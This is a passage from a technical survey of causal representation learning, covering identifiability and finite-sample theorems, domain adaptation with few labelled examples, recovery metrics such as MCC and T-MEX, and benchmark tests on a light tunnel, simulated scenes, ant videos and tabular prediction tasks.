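where $D$ rescales the columns and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The estimated graph is exactly right if every nonzero causal coefficient is at least of order

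$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2\log(pn)}{n}}.$$

Ignoring the constant, this is 0.37 for 10 latent variables and 100 sensors with 10,000 observations, and 0.13 with 100,000. An arrow weaker than this might go undetected. The constant must also depend on how different the noise ratios are.

Quadrupling the data halves these errors, apart from the logarithm. According to Lee and colleagues, the only earlier error bound for noiseless linear mixing shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. That bound also requires at least as many environments as latent variables, up to a constant factor.

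The bound on the mixing matrix is less informative than it looks. Without measurement noise, all readings taken with the finger clamped lie in one plane, and two of them are generally enough to determine it. A few observations per environment therefore determine the whole mixing matrix exactly, up to order and scale. Sampling error matters for the graph, which depends on estimated variances. It would also matter for the mixing matrix if the sensors were noisy, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

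### Noisy sensors with a known graph

*Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* allows Gaussian sensor noise but gives the learner the graph and the intervention targets. Its main method also assumes that different latent variables move the readings in perpendicular directions. It alternates between estimating the latent variables and estimating the mixing matrix.

To estimate the latent variables it uses Tweedie's formula. If a reading $y$ is a latent value plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate of that value is

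$$y+\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dy}\log f(y),$$

where $f$ is the density of readings in that environment. Suppose the finger position has mean zero and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1. The formula then gives $0.8y$, so a reading of 2 becomes an estimate of 1.6. If someone clamps the finger at 0, all the variation in the readings is noise, and the formula turns the same reading into 0. A learner that pooled the two environments would get both estimates wrong.

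One simulation used a chain of four latent variables, with 100 sensors and 2,000 observations per environment. Estimates of the latent variables were most accurate when the method used the true graph or just the true causal order. They were less accurate when it ignored the environment labels, and accuracy fell gradually as more variables were wrongly marked as intervened on.

In a more realistic test, the latent variables were real measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells under nine conditions, and only the sensors were simulated. The method had roughly half the median error of approaches that don't correct for noise, but a version that ignored the environment labels was competitive. The benefit came much more from removing noise than from causal information. The method is supported by experiments like this one, but it has no proved error rate like that of Lee and colleagues.

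### A few labelled examples from the new environment

Finite data also limit how much a predictor gains from causal knowledge. Suppose a learner has plenty of labelled data from old environments and $n_Q$ labelled examples from a new one. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for linear regression on directly measured features. Each candidate predictor uses a different subset of the features and is fitted to the old data. Causal knowledge reduces the number of candidates.

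A candidate's risk margin $\Delta$ is its mean squared error in the new environment minus that of the best candidate. With enough old data, the learner can match the best candidate if all the other margins exceed a constant times

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{n_Q}.$$

For 4 candidates and 200 examples, that is $1.39/200\approx0.007$, ignoring the constant. The usual guarantee for picking the candidate with the lowest error on those examples involves the square root of this ratio, about 0.083.

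The smaller threshold is possible because similar predictors make similar errors. If one candidate is the best possible linear predictor, the mean squared distance between its predictions and another candidate's is exactly $\Delta$. The difference between their squared errors on a single example then has a standard deviation of order $\sqrt\Delta$. Averaging over $n_Q$ examples reduces this to $\sqrt{\Delta/n_Q}$, which is smaller than $\Delta$ once $n_Q$ exceeds $1/\Delta$. The argument works only if some candidate is close to the best possible predictor, so the theorem requires the best candidate's excess error to be small compared with the margins or with the threshold.

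The procedure of Kostin and colleagues first fits a regression to the new examples alone and rejects candidates too far from it. If none are left, it uses that regression, so outdated data can't do much harm. Otherwise it averages the remaining candidates, giving more weight to accurate ones, rejects those far from the average, and repeats.

They also prove a matching lower bound for two candidates. With fewer than about $1/\Delta$ new examples, no algorithm can reliably keep its excess error below $\Delta/8$ in every problem with margin $\Delta$. Whether longer lists require the logarithmic factor is an open question.

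### Why large shifts help

In one of their examples, the task is to predict skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. In a new population, both causes and one symptom's mechanism shift by an amount $t$, while the other symptom responds to the disease as before. Four of the candidates have these errors:

| Features used | Error in the new population | $t=1.2$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | $2+t^2$ | 3.44 | 11 |
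| Both causes | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | $\tfrac12$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four features | $\tfrac13+\tfrac19t^2$ | 0.493 | 1.33 |

At $t=1.2$ the two best candidates differ by less than 0.007, so 200 examples may not show which is better, but choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. At $t=3$ the predictor that uses everything is clearly worse than the invariant ones, and a few examples can show this. Kostin and colleagues prove that in linear models with additive shifts, the extra error of non-invariant predictors generally grows with the square of the shift. Doubling a large shift therefore cuts the number of examples needed to reject them to about a quarter. The two invariant predictors in the table differ by 0.5 whatever the size of the shift.

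If the training environments differ only in one of the causes, invariant causal prediction returns only that cause, and the resulting predictor is the worst in the table. Keeping every subset that passed the invariance test is better, because one of them gives the best invariant predictor.

Their simulations qualify the claim that causal knowledge is most useful under large shifts. With four new examples and a moderate shift, longer lists of candidates led to larger errors. Under a large shift, the best invariant predictor was selected even from the list of all 16 subsets, which requires no causal knowledge. As the shift grows, it becomes more valuable to have an invariant candidate on the list, but not to identify it in advance, because the new examples are enough to identify it.

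They also tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with lamps, polarisers and sensors. The old data came from three environments with 10,000 observations each, and the new environment was an intervention that did not appear in the old data. Ordinary regression on the old data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had low error even with few new examples, and with more of them it did better than simply selecting the best-scoring candidate.

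A second test involved predicting brightness from camera images of the tunnel, using features from a pretrained network. The 21 candidates came from different training methods and combinations of environments. As examples accumulated, only the new procedure successfully moved from the best candidate to a predictor fitted on the new data. In both tests, the procedure's constants were set by a rule of thumb, which doesn't guarantee that the theorem's conditions hold.

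### Nearly equal distributions, unrelated representations

Even with unlimited data, a learner can stop training slightly short of a perfect fit. In the earlier example with variances of 2 and 2.02, the model that mixes finger and lamp fits almost perfectly. In the second environment, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is about 0.00001.

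*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a similar failure can occur in classifiers. The model computes a vector $f(x)$ for each image and a vector $g(y)$ for each label, and gives label $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough, a linear map turns one model's image vectors into the other's. But if the probabilities differ even slightly, as measured by an arbitrarily small divergence, the image vectors can be far from linearly related.

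The construction rearranges the groups of image vectors that belong to different labels. The vector for a cat picture might lie near the dog vectors in one model and near the truck vectors in the other. Both models give the cat label a probability close to one and differ only in how they split the rest among the wrong labels. As the label vectors grow longer, the wrong labels' probabilities approach zero, so this difference hardly affects the divergence. In a numerical example, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the average correlation between the two sets of image vectors, after the best linear matching, stayed at about 0.001 or less.

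They found a similar rearrangement in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other, although the networks had similar test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their distributions were not nearly equal.

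Nielsen and colleagues do give a guarantee for a stricter distance, which compares log probabilities and so reveals differences between very unlikely labels. If two models are within $\varepsilon$ of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of coordinates. The dissimilarity is never more than 1, so for two coordinates the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. The two photograph networks were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative. The theorems also concern classifiers' representations, which need not be causal variables.

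### When the mixing function is slightly different

A theorem's guarantee can also fail because the true mixing function lies just outside the class the theorem assumes. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, explain why some theorems then guarantee nothing useful. Piecewise linear functions, for example, can approximate any continuous function if they have enough pieces. Suppose the latent variables are identifiable when the mixing is piecewise linear but not when it can be any invertible continuous function. Some piecewise linear function then comes arbitrarily close to a solution with the wrong latent variables, and no realistic amount of data can distinguish the two.

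One example uses two Gaussian latent variables. Rotating each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin twists the plane but leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged. A piecewise linear approximation of this twist is identifiable in theory, up to affine mixing, but it produces almost the same data distribution as no mixing. A variational autoencoder initialized at the correct solution moved away from it during training and ended at a simple rotation of the data.

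For mixing functions that nearly preserve small distances, approximate recovery is possible. Let $\Theta$ measure how far the mixing function is from preserving small distances, averaged over the latent space. If the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, and some regularity conditions hold, the learner can find estimates whose average correlation with the true variables is at least

$$1-C\,\Theta^2$$

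when $\Theta$ is small enough. The proof borrows a result from the mathematics of elastic materials: a map that is close to some rotation at every point must be close to a single affine map overall. Linear ICA then removes the affine mixing. The affine step doesn't require independence, so it could also prepare data for methods that allow causal links, though the combined error would need its own proof.

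The learner must find the least distorting model that fits the data, which is a hard optimisation problem. A camera may also distort distances badly. For example, the same finger movement changes the pixel values by about twice as much under a lamp twice as bright. Buchholz and Schölkopf cite some reasons to expect small distortion, including a proof that certain random functions come closer to preserving distances as the number of outputs grows. Their results don't cover measurement noise or finite samples.

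The square in the bound also means that a learned variable can correlate strongly with the true one and still contain a noticeable amount of another. If the learned variable is $z_1+\varepsilon z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent with variance 1, its correlation with $z_1$ is $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, which is 0.995 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. A correlation of 0.97, which Ahuja and colleagues counted as successful recovery, is compatible with $\varepsilon=0.25$.

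Small errors of this kind remove the guarantee against unrestricted shifts, so approximate recovery protects a predictor only if the shift is limited too. Suppose the robot predicts the cube's position from a learned finger variable that equals the finger position plus a tenth of the marble position. If someone holds the marble at $m$, the mean squared error is $1+0.01m^2$. That is 1.16 for $m=4$ and 10 for $m=30$, compared with 1 when the robot uses the true finger position.

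### Ambiguous observations and the number of latent variables

When the cube is hidden behind the finger, the mixing function isn't invertible, and even a perfect model can give only probabilities for the cube's position. In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) prove a result about such probabilities for one discrete hidden cause. Their setting has an input $X$, a label $Y$ and a hidden class $Z$ that influences both. The training data also include a proxy $S$, a discrete measurement that depends on $Z$ but is independent of $X$ once $Z$ is known. For example, family income and a father's occupation can be proxies for socioeconomic status.

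The proxy must have a different distribution for each class, and none of these distributions may be a linear combination of the others. For every class there must also be some input that indicates it with probability at least $\eta$, where $\eta$ exceeds ½. Any two models that fit the data and meet these conditions then agree on the class probabilities of every input, up to the order of the classes and an error of order

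$$\frac{1-\eta}{2\eta-1}.$$

Ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.01 for $\eta=0.99$, 0.125 for $\eta=0.9$ and 2 for $\eta=0.6$. The last value is useless because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Prashant and colleagues argue that $\eta$ approaches 1 when inputs have many informative features.

This is enough to adapt a predictor when only the frequencies of the classes change. Suppose two classes are equally common in training, and the predictor gives an input probability 0.8 of being in class 1 and 0.2 of being in class 2. If class 1 makes up only 20% of a new population, the learner multiplies the first probability by 0.2/0.5 and the second by 0.8/0.5. Both products are 0.32, so the classes are now equally likely for this input. The learner can estimate the new frequencies from unlabelled inputs.

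The data also determine the number of classes. For each input, the distribution of the proxy is a weighted average of one distribution per class. With two classes, all these averages lie on a line segment, so if they do not, there are more than two classes. The number of continuous latent variables can be found in a similar way. If the mixing function is smooth and invertible and there is no noise, the photographs form a surface with as many dimensions as there are latent variables. Sensor noise spreads the photographs off this surface, so with finite data a weak latent variable can be hard to tell from noise.

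### Which assumptions data can contradict

Data can contradict some of the assumptions behind these theorems, but not all of them:

| Assumption | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Each intervention changes one mechanism, in a linear model | A change of rank 3 or more in the inverse covariance |
| A hidden cause has two classes | Proxy distributions that don't lie on one line segment |
| The target depends on certain features in the same way in all training environments | A difference in that dependence between two of them |
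| The dependence will be the same in a new environment | Data from the new environment |
| The mixing function is piecewise linear, with any number of pieces | No finite dataset |
| The latent variables are independent, with one dataset and any smooth mixing function | No dataset, because independent coordinates always exist |
| The scene changed between environments and the camera did not | No dataset, unless the model restricts how each may change |

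Kostin and colleagues stress that source data alone cannot establish invariance in a new environment. For example, the earlier predictor that averaged two marbles was invariant in both training environments but not in the next one.

A failed test may not show which assumption is wrong. Kostin and colleagues applied invariant causal prediction to the activity of ten genes in human cells, and the test rejected every subset of features. They suspect hidden common causes and perhaps nonlinear effects, but an intervention that changed the target gene's own mechanism could have led to the same result. They kept all 512 subsets as candidates, giving up causal knowledge and relying instead on labelled cells from the new environment.

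## Tests on physical systems, simulations and benchmarks

Tests on data are needed to check both whether the methods recover hidden causes and, separately, whether using causes improves prediction under distribution shift. Causes could help with prediction even if no method can recover hidden ones, because many causes are already recorded in data such as medical records and censuses.

### How researchers score recovery

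To score a method, researchers need to know the true latent variables, so most tests use simulations or devices with settings they control. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, compute it by correlating every true variable with every learned one, choosing the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the largest total, and averaging:

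$$\mathrm{MCC}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\mathrm{corr}(z_i,\hat z_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

For blocks of variables, researchers usually report $R^2$, the share of the true block's variance that a regression on the learned block explains. For graphs, they use the structural Hamming distance, which counts missing, extra and reversed arrows.

These scores can be misleading when one latent variable causes another. Suppose the cube's position is $Z_2=3Z_1+N_2$, where the finger position $Z_1$ and the noise $N_2$ are independent with variance 1. An encoder that outputs the finger position twice and ignores the cube has an MCC of about 0.97, because the two positions have a correlation of $3/\sqrt{10}\approx0.95$. The $R^2$ for the cube's position is 0.9.

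Yao, Huang and colleagues, in *The third pillar of causal analysis?* (2025), object to $R^2$ because it measures how well one variable predicts another, whether or not the encoder has separated them. They also object to MCC, because a learned variable $aZ_2+bZ_3$ can score close to the maximum of 1 when $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ are strongly dependent. They overstate this slightly by saying that the mixture still scores exactly 1, which happens only if $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ are perfectly correlated. They also show that a method can find every arrow correctly from mixed variables. If $Z_2+Z_1$ replaces the cube's position, for instance, the arrow still runs from the finger to the mixture.

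A model's score can also depend on how its learned variables are paired with the true ones. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, trained an unsupervised autoencoder with four latent variables on simulated images of water flowing from a vessel. They scored it with the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which also detects nonlinear relations. The same model scored from 13% to 67%, depending on the pairing.

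Yao, Huang and colleagues propose treating each learned variable as a measuring instrument and checking which true variables it responds to. For each learned variable $\hat z_j$ and each true variable $z_i$, they test whether the two are independent given all the other true variables. The T-MEX score is the number of disagreements between the test results and the pattern guaranteed by an identifiability theorem. A perfect representation scores 0, apart from testing errors. The encoder that outputs the finger position twice scores 2, because its second output should respond only to the cube but responds only to the finger.

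In one simulation, a hidden variable influenced both a treatment and its outcome, so an analyst had to adjust for it to estimate the treatment's effect. Yao, Huang and colleagues compared three encoders on 50 datasets of 4,096 observations each:

| Encoder | $R^2$, intended variable | $R^2$, two other variables | T-MEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Insufficiently trained | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 | 1.18 |
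| Well trained, then deliberately mixed with the other variables | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 | 2.00 |

The error in the estimated treatment effect followed the T-MEX score much more closely than it followed the gap between the $R^2$ values. Judged by that gap, the deliberately mixed encoder appears to separate the variables best.

Like the older scores, T-MEX can only be used where the true variables have been measured. Independence tests lose power as the number of variables grows, so a good score may only mean that the tests missed a dependence. With enough data, even a negligible dependence on a second variable counts as a full disagreement.

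### The light tunnel

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* reports the most informative test of recovery on a real system so far. Gamella, Bing and Runge used a light tunnel like the one in the tests by Kostin and colleagues. A lamp at one end has adjustable red, green and blue brightness. Its light passes through two polarising filters, whose angles the experimenter sets, and reaches a camera. Sensors along the way measure light intensity, the lamp's current and the filter angles. The three brightness settings and two filter angles are the latent variables, and the learner gets only images and sensor readings.

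The optics are simple. Pixel values are roughly linear in the lamp settings until the camera overexposes, and the polarisers multiply the light's intensity by $\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2)$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their angles. A small neural network can imitate the images well. But the lamp flickers and the sensors are noisy, and the polarisers change the relative strength of these two disturbances, so the noise isn't simply added to a clean image.

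The experimenters chose the distribution of the tunnel's settings, including the causal links between them. The tunnel therefore tests assumptions about the mixing function, but not whether real causes follow a structural causal model.

They tested three methods whose theory is covered in earlier sections: the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, the multi-view method of Yao, Xu and colleagues, and CITRIS. They gave each method the kind of data it requires and used the original code where possible. Before the main tests, they ran the methods on synthetic data like that in the original papers. They later repeated the tests with a noise-free simulator in place of the tunnel. The table gives averages over five random initialisations for two of the methods.

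| Method | Score | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC (1 is best) | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive | Wrong arrows (0 is best) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | $R^2$ with the matching variable (1 is best) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS | Highest $R^2$ with a wrong variable (0 is best) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method received 10,000 images from each of six environments, which were a baseline and one intervention per setting. On real images, its five runs produced very different graphs. An average of 7.6 wrong arrows is a very poor result, because five variables form only ten pairs.

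The multi-view method compared the camera images with three groups of sensor readings. The images and the lamp sensors share the three colour settings, while the images and each angle sensor share one polariser angle. The method should keep the shared settings and discard the rest. It kept the shared settings somewhat better than the others, but the difference was barely noticeable for the angles, even though each angle sensor reads its angle almost perfectly. A separate check confirmed that the images contain the angles, so the encoder had failed to extract them. Results on the simulator were similar.

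These results don't contradict the identifiability theorems, which describe models that fit unlimited data perfectly. The contrastive method probably did poorly because its implementation assumes noise-free mixing and the data were noisy. It did fairly well once the simulator removed the noise. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes it hard for the method to detect interventions.

The other two methods did no better without noise, so noise can't explain their failures. These look like estimation failures, in which training doesn't find the solution the theory describes. CITRIS has many interacting parts, and the experimenters couldn't determine which one failed. They also left out a model-selection step from the original CITRIS study because it requires the true latent values, which a real application wouldn't have.

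Reproducibility was also a problem. Many methods had no usable public code, which limited what could be tested, and changes to preprocessing or network architecture drastically altered some results. When a method fails, a practitioner may therefore not know whether the data violate an assumption or the network needs different settings.

The test is meant to rule out methods, since one that fails on such a simple device will probably fail on harder systems. A method that passes could still fail elsewhere.

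### Simulated scenes

CausalVerse's scenes are visually richer than the tunnel's, but they are simulated and lack natural sensor noise. It contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 scenes, which include falling objects, robot manipulation and traffic. The number of latent variables ranges from 3 to more than 100, and users can change the causal structure or add environments.

Chen and colleagues tested four methods on three image scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and refracted light. As an upper bound, they also trained a network directly on the true latent values.

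| Method | Average MCC | Average $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Varied environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Paired views | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Sparse mechanisms | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The top row shows that the network can read the variables off the images when it is trained on their true values. Three of the four other methods retain most of this information but don't separate it into individual variables. The high $R^2$ values are weak evidence for block recovery, because a block must also contain nothing else, and an encoder that kept every detail of the image would also score near 1.

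Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scenes did not satisfy all of the methods' assumptions. The method based on varied environments needs at least $2n_s+1$ of them, where $n_s$ is the number of latent variables that change, so four environments are enough for only one such variable. The guarantees for contrastive learning and paired views cover only blocks of latent variables, so a low MCC does not contradict them.

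The experimenters then regenerated the spring scene with enough environments, and the first method's MCC rose clearly. In a separate test on images of people indoors, wrong environment labels reduced the method's $R^2$ to −6.8, far worse than a constant guess. Both results suggest that the assumption matters in practice as well as in the proof.

Video was harder. Five methods designed for time series had MCCs between 0.17 and 0.25 on two scenes. Their $R^2$ values were lower for falling objects than for the robot, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the falling objects' small size. In *Causality meets reality* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, where several of them work, Guangyi Chen named object resolution as the most surprising obstacle. So part of the difficulty is detecting the object at all, which identifiability theorems assume is possible.

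### Reruns of a published method

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed tried to reproduce the published results of CausalVAE, an autoencoder with a built-in causal graph. They ran the public code ten times on simulated images of a pendulum and its shadow, and on the water images. The table gives MIC in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Images | Published | All ten runs | Best five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
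| Pendulum | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 69.1 ± 21.7 | 81.2 ± 5.9 |
| Water flow | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 57.3 ± 26.6 | 74.1 ± 1.0 |

Good runs matched the published score on the water images, but even the best five runs on the pendulum averaged well below the published score there. Results varied widely between runs, as they did among the 12,000 autoencoders trained by Locatello and colleagues, although CausalVAE is trained with labels.

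The original study also reported results on photographs of faces, but the released code doesn't cover them. Later studies used between 20,000 and 200,000 images from the same collection, often without reporting the number, so their scores aren't comparable.

The causal graphs for these faces are also doubtful. One has an arrow from gender to whether the eyes are open. It also implies that gender and smiling are independent, which statistical tests on the photographs reject. An earlier study dealt with this by discarding images until the dependence disappeared. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed suspect that hidden common causes explain the dependence. They also object to an arrow from age to baldness because some young people are bald, but this is a poor argument, since a cause doesn't have to determine its effect. They are right, though, that if the reference graph is wrong, agreement with it is not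 evidence of recovery.

One proposed way to resolve conflicts between scores is to plot eight of them in a chart and use its area as a single number. After normalisation, this number is the average of the eight scores. By this measure, CausalVAE came last of three models on the pendulum, with 0.53 against 0.59 for the other two, although it had the highest MIC. A different selection of scores could reverse the ranking, so the average doesn't show which model is best for a given purpose.

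### Ant videos

The clearest benefit on real data comes from ecology, and it didn't require recovering hidden variables without labels. The ISTAnt videos mentioned earlier come from a randomised trial of how exposure to a substance affects grooming in ants. Labelling every frame by hand takes too long, so researchers train a classifier on a few labelled videos and use it to label the rest.

A classifier that misses grooming more often in exposed ants than in the others distorts the estimated effect, even if its overall accuracy is high. The labelled frames also aren't a random sample, because biologists label whole recordings.

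Yao, Rancati and colleagues cut this bias to about a fifth of its original size in one sampling scheme by penalising differences in the classifier's error between recordings. The penalty, called risk extrapolation, came from research on prediction in new environments. The creators of ISTAnt had found that existing multi-view and interventional methods for causal representation learning didn't directly apply, because their assumptions didn't match the experiment.

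Yao, Huang and colleagues later computed the T-MEX score for 2,400 classifiers trained on these videos, and analysed the classifiers with an accuracy above 80%. A good classifier's output should depend on grooming but, once grooming is known, not on exposure. Classifiers that passed this test had less bias on average than those that failed (p = 0.0047).

These studies support using a known invariance to reduce bias in a scientific measurement. They provide little evidence about whether a learner can discover the causes by itself, because people had already defined grooming and labelled examples of it.

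### Causal features against all features

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for predicting in new environments, including invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, on several image datasets. No method systematically beat ordinary training, according to Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They also report that Gardner and colleagues found much the same for tabular data in 2023.

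Such comparisons test training methods, which may fail to find the causes. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing the causes themselves. They took 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from different environments. For every task they consulted the research literature and sorted the features:

- Causal features almost certainly influence the target, and an influence in the other direction is hard to argue for.
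- Arguably causal features include these and any others that plausibly influence the target, even if the target may also influence them.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the target.

For diabetes, education and former smoking count as causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure is anti-causal. The environments are racial groups.

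Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of models on each set of features, including tree ensembles and neural networks, and chose the best ones using only data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were more accurate than those with only causal features, both in the training environments and in the new one. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causal models in the new environment. Models with the arguably causal features did better than those with only the strictly causal ones, and adding anti-causal features to the causal set improved accuracy in new environments. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods, which they could apply in eight tasks, typically did about as well as standard models trained on one of the two causal sets. Changing the classification of any single feature didn't alter the conclusions.

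This is strong evidence against discarding every feature that isn't a known cause. As Nastl and Hardt stress, it doesn't refute the minimax argument, which concerns the worst case over unrestricted interventions, whereas each task measures accuracy under one naturally occurring shift. In their simulations, as in the earlier marble example, causal features did better only under strong shifts.

The causal sets were also incomplete. They contained between 4 and 20 features, and the set for deaths in hospital had only 5 of 7,491. The minimax argument requires all the direct causes and no hidden common causes. Even with a complete set and an unchanged mechanism, accuracy on a yes-or-no target can fall in a new population because more people there are borderline cases.

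Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked more closely at three of the tasks with the largest gaps: income, public health coverage and voting. They used the original study's plots of how much each feature's relation to the target changed between environments. This relation had changed most for many of the features labelled causal, such as race in the income task and age in the health coverage task, and had hardly changed for many features not labelled causal. A model with all the features could therefore rely on stable ones that the causal model lacked.

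They conclude that either the labels are wrong or hidden common causes are at work. But the target's relation to a single cause can also change because the target's other causes have a different distribution in the new environment, even if the full mechanism is the same. So the plots explain why all the features helped, but they don't show which labels were wrong.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a target

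$$y=ax+s\,b^\top r+\text{noise},$$

with $s=1$ in training. When $s$ stayed at 1, the model that used both $x$ and $r$ won. When $s$ changed to −1, the model that used only $x$ won. They call $r$ non-causal, but $r$ appears in the equation that generates $y$, which makes it a cause whose effect reverses. The simulation is a good illustration of the danger of unstable features, but it doesn't show that stable features are the causal ones.

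If a distribution shift is too mild to cancel the advantage of non-causal features, models that use those features will score better whatever the causal structure. Researchers should therefore check that the relevant relations change substantially between training and test data before using a benchmark to judge causal methods.

Other recent results are mixed. Behnam and Wang's method for choosing among invariance conditions beat invariant risk minimisation on coloured digits but still scored below chance. Kostin and colleagues had more success with a light tunnel, but they also used a few labelled examples from the new environment, which makes the task easier because the examples can show that a supposedly invariant predictor has failed.

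### Disentanglement and new combinations

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero and colleagues tested whether models that represent each factor with a separate variable can handle new combinations of familiar values. They trained autoencoders on simple images with some combinations left out, then asked them to reconstruct images with the missing combinations. The models generalised only weakly, however disentangled they were. Decoders given perfectly disentangled factors as input also generalised weakly, so failure to recover the factors can't have been the only problem.

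This agrees with the theory of additive decoders, which requires restricting the decoder as well as recovering the variables. It also fits 2025 experiments by Farid and colleagues, in which the choice of training objective strongly affected whether image generators could produce combinations missing from the training data.

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed compared CausalVAE with two ordinary autoencoders on the pendulum images. CausalVAE had a higher MIC, at 0.74 against 0.41 and 0.43. But when they changed the latent variables to generate new images, the distance between the generated and real image distributions was 169 for CausalVAE and about 15 for the other two. CausalVAE also reconstructed ordinary images less accurately, so a weak decoder may explain both the larger distance and the poorer reconstructions. The distance measures only realism, not whether the shadow is in the right place for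 the new pendulum angle. With simulated data, researchers can check the shadow directly by making the same change in the simulator and comparing the two images.

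## What identifiability results say about large pretrained models

Developers train language models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and train many image models to match two edited copies of the same picture. Neither task is defined in terms of causal variables, and developers supply no causal graph or intervention targets. The models still do well on many other tasks, while methods designed to recover causes failed on a light tunnel with five settings.

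At least three explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. The training data may be so broad that few test conditions are new. Ordinary training may recover latent variables without anyone intending it. Or the models may rely on features like the marble's position, which work in the usual tests but will fail when a shift breaks their link to the target.

*Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025), which calls for an identifiability theory grounded in experiments, cites evidence for the first explanation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) found that larger datasets had seemed to improve performance on unfamiliar data because the training sets had come to include the test conditions. Identifiability theory is mainly relevant to the second explanation.

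### Two models with equal output probabilities

The classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues compared give each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that some contrastive methods and language models such as BERT and GPT-3 have the same form, and prove that equal probabilities imply linearly related representations. Suppose a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities for every input. Dividing the probabilities of two answers $a$ and $b$ cancels the normalising constant, and taking logarithms gives

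$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^\top f(x)=\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)^\top f'(x).$$

If the vectors have $M$ coordinates, choose $M$ pairs of answers and write their differences as the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$. Then

$$L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f'(x)=(L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x),$$

provided both matrices are invertible. The matrix in front of $f(x)$ is the same for every input, so the two representations differ only by an invertible linear map, however nonlinear the networks are. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement on $L$ and $L'$ the diversity condition. It takes at least $M+1$ possible answers.

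For example, suppose a classifier with two coordinates labels the cube "near", "far" or "hidden". In model 1, the vectors for "near" and "far" differ from the one for "hidden" by (1, 0) and (0, 1). In model 2, the differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1). A photograph with $f=(2,0)$ in model 1 must have $f'=(1,1)$ in model 2. Both models make "near" $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as either alternative.

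The entries of $L^\top f(x)$ are the log odds between answers, so under the diversity condition $f(x)$ contains the same information as the answer probabilities. If lamp brightness never affects those probabilities, $f(x)$ contains no information about brightness. The theorem compares two models with each other, so both may rely on the same misleading background.

### When classification recovers the true latent variables

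A theorem needs assumptions about the data to connect the representation to the true latent variables. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that the latent vector $z$ lies on a sphere and that each class $c$ has a centre $v_c$ there. Within a class, $z$ has a density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,v_c^\top z)$, which resembles a Gaussian on the sphere centred at $v_c$. They also assume that an unknown one-to-one function maps $z$ to the image.

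If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=\kappa\,(v_a-v_b)^\top z.$$

The log odds are therefore linear in $z$. A perfectly trained classifier reproduces them as a linear function of $f(x)$. If there are enough classes and they are spread out widely enough, $f(x)$ must be a linear function of $z$. The labels need not mean anything to a person, since the same argument works if every training image is its own class and the learner must recognise edited copies of it.

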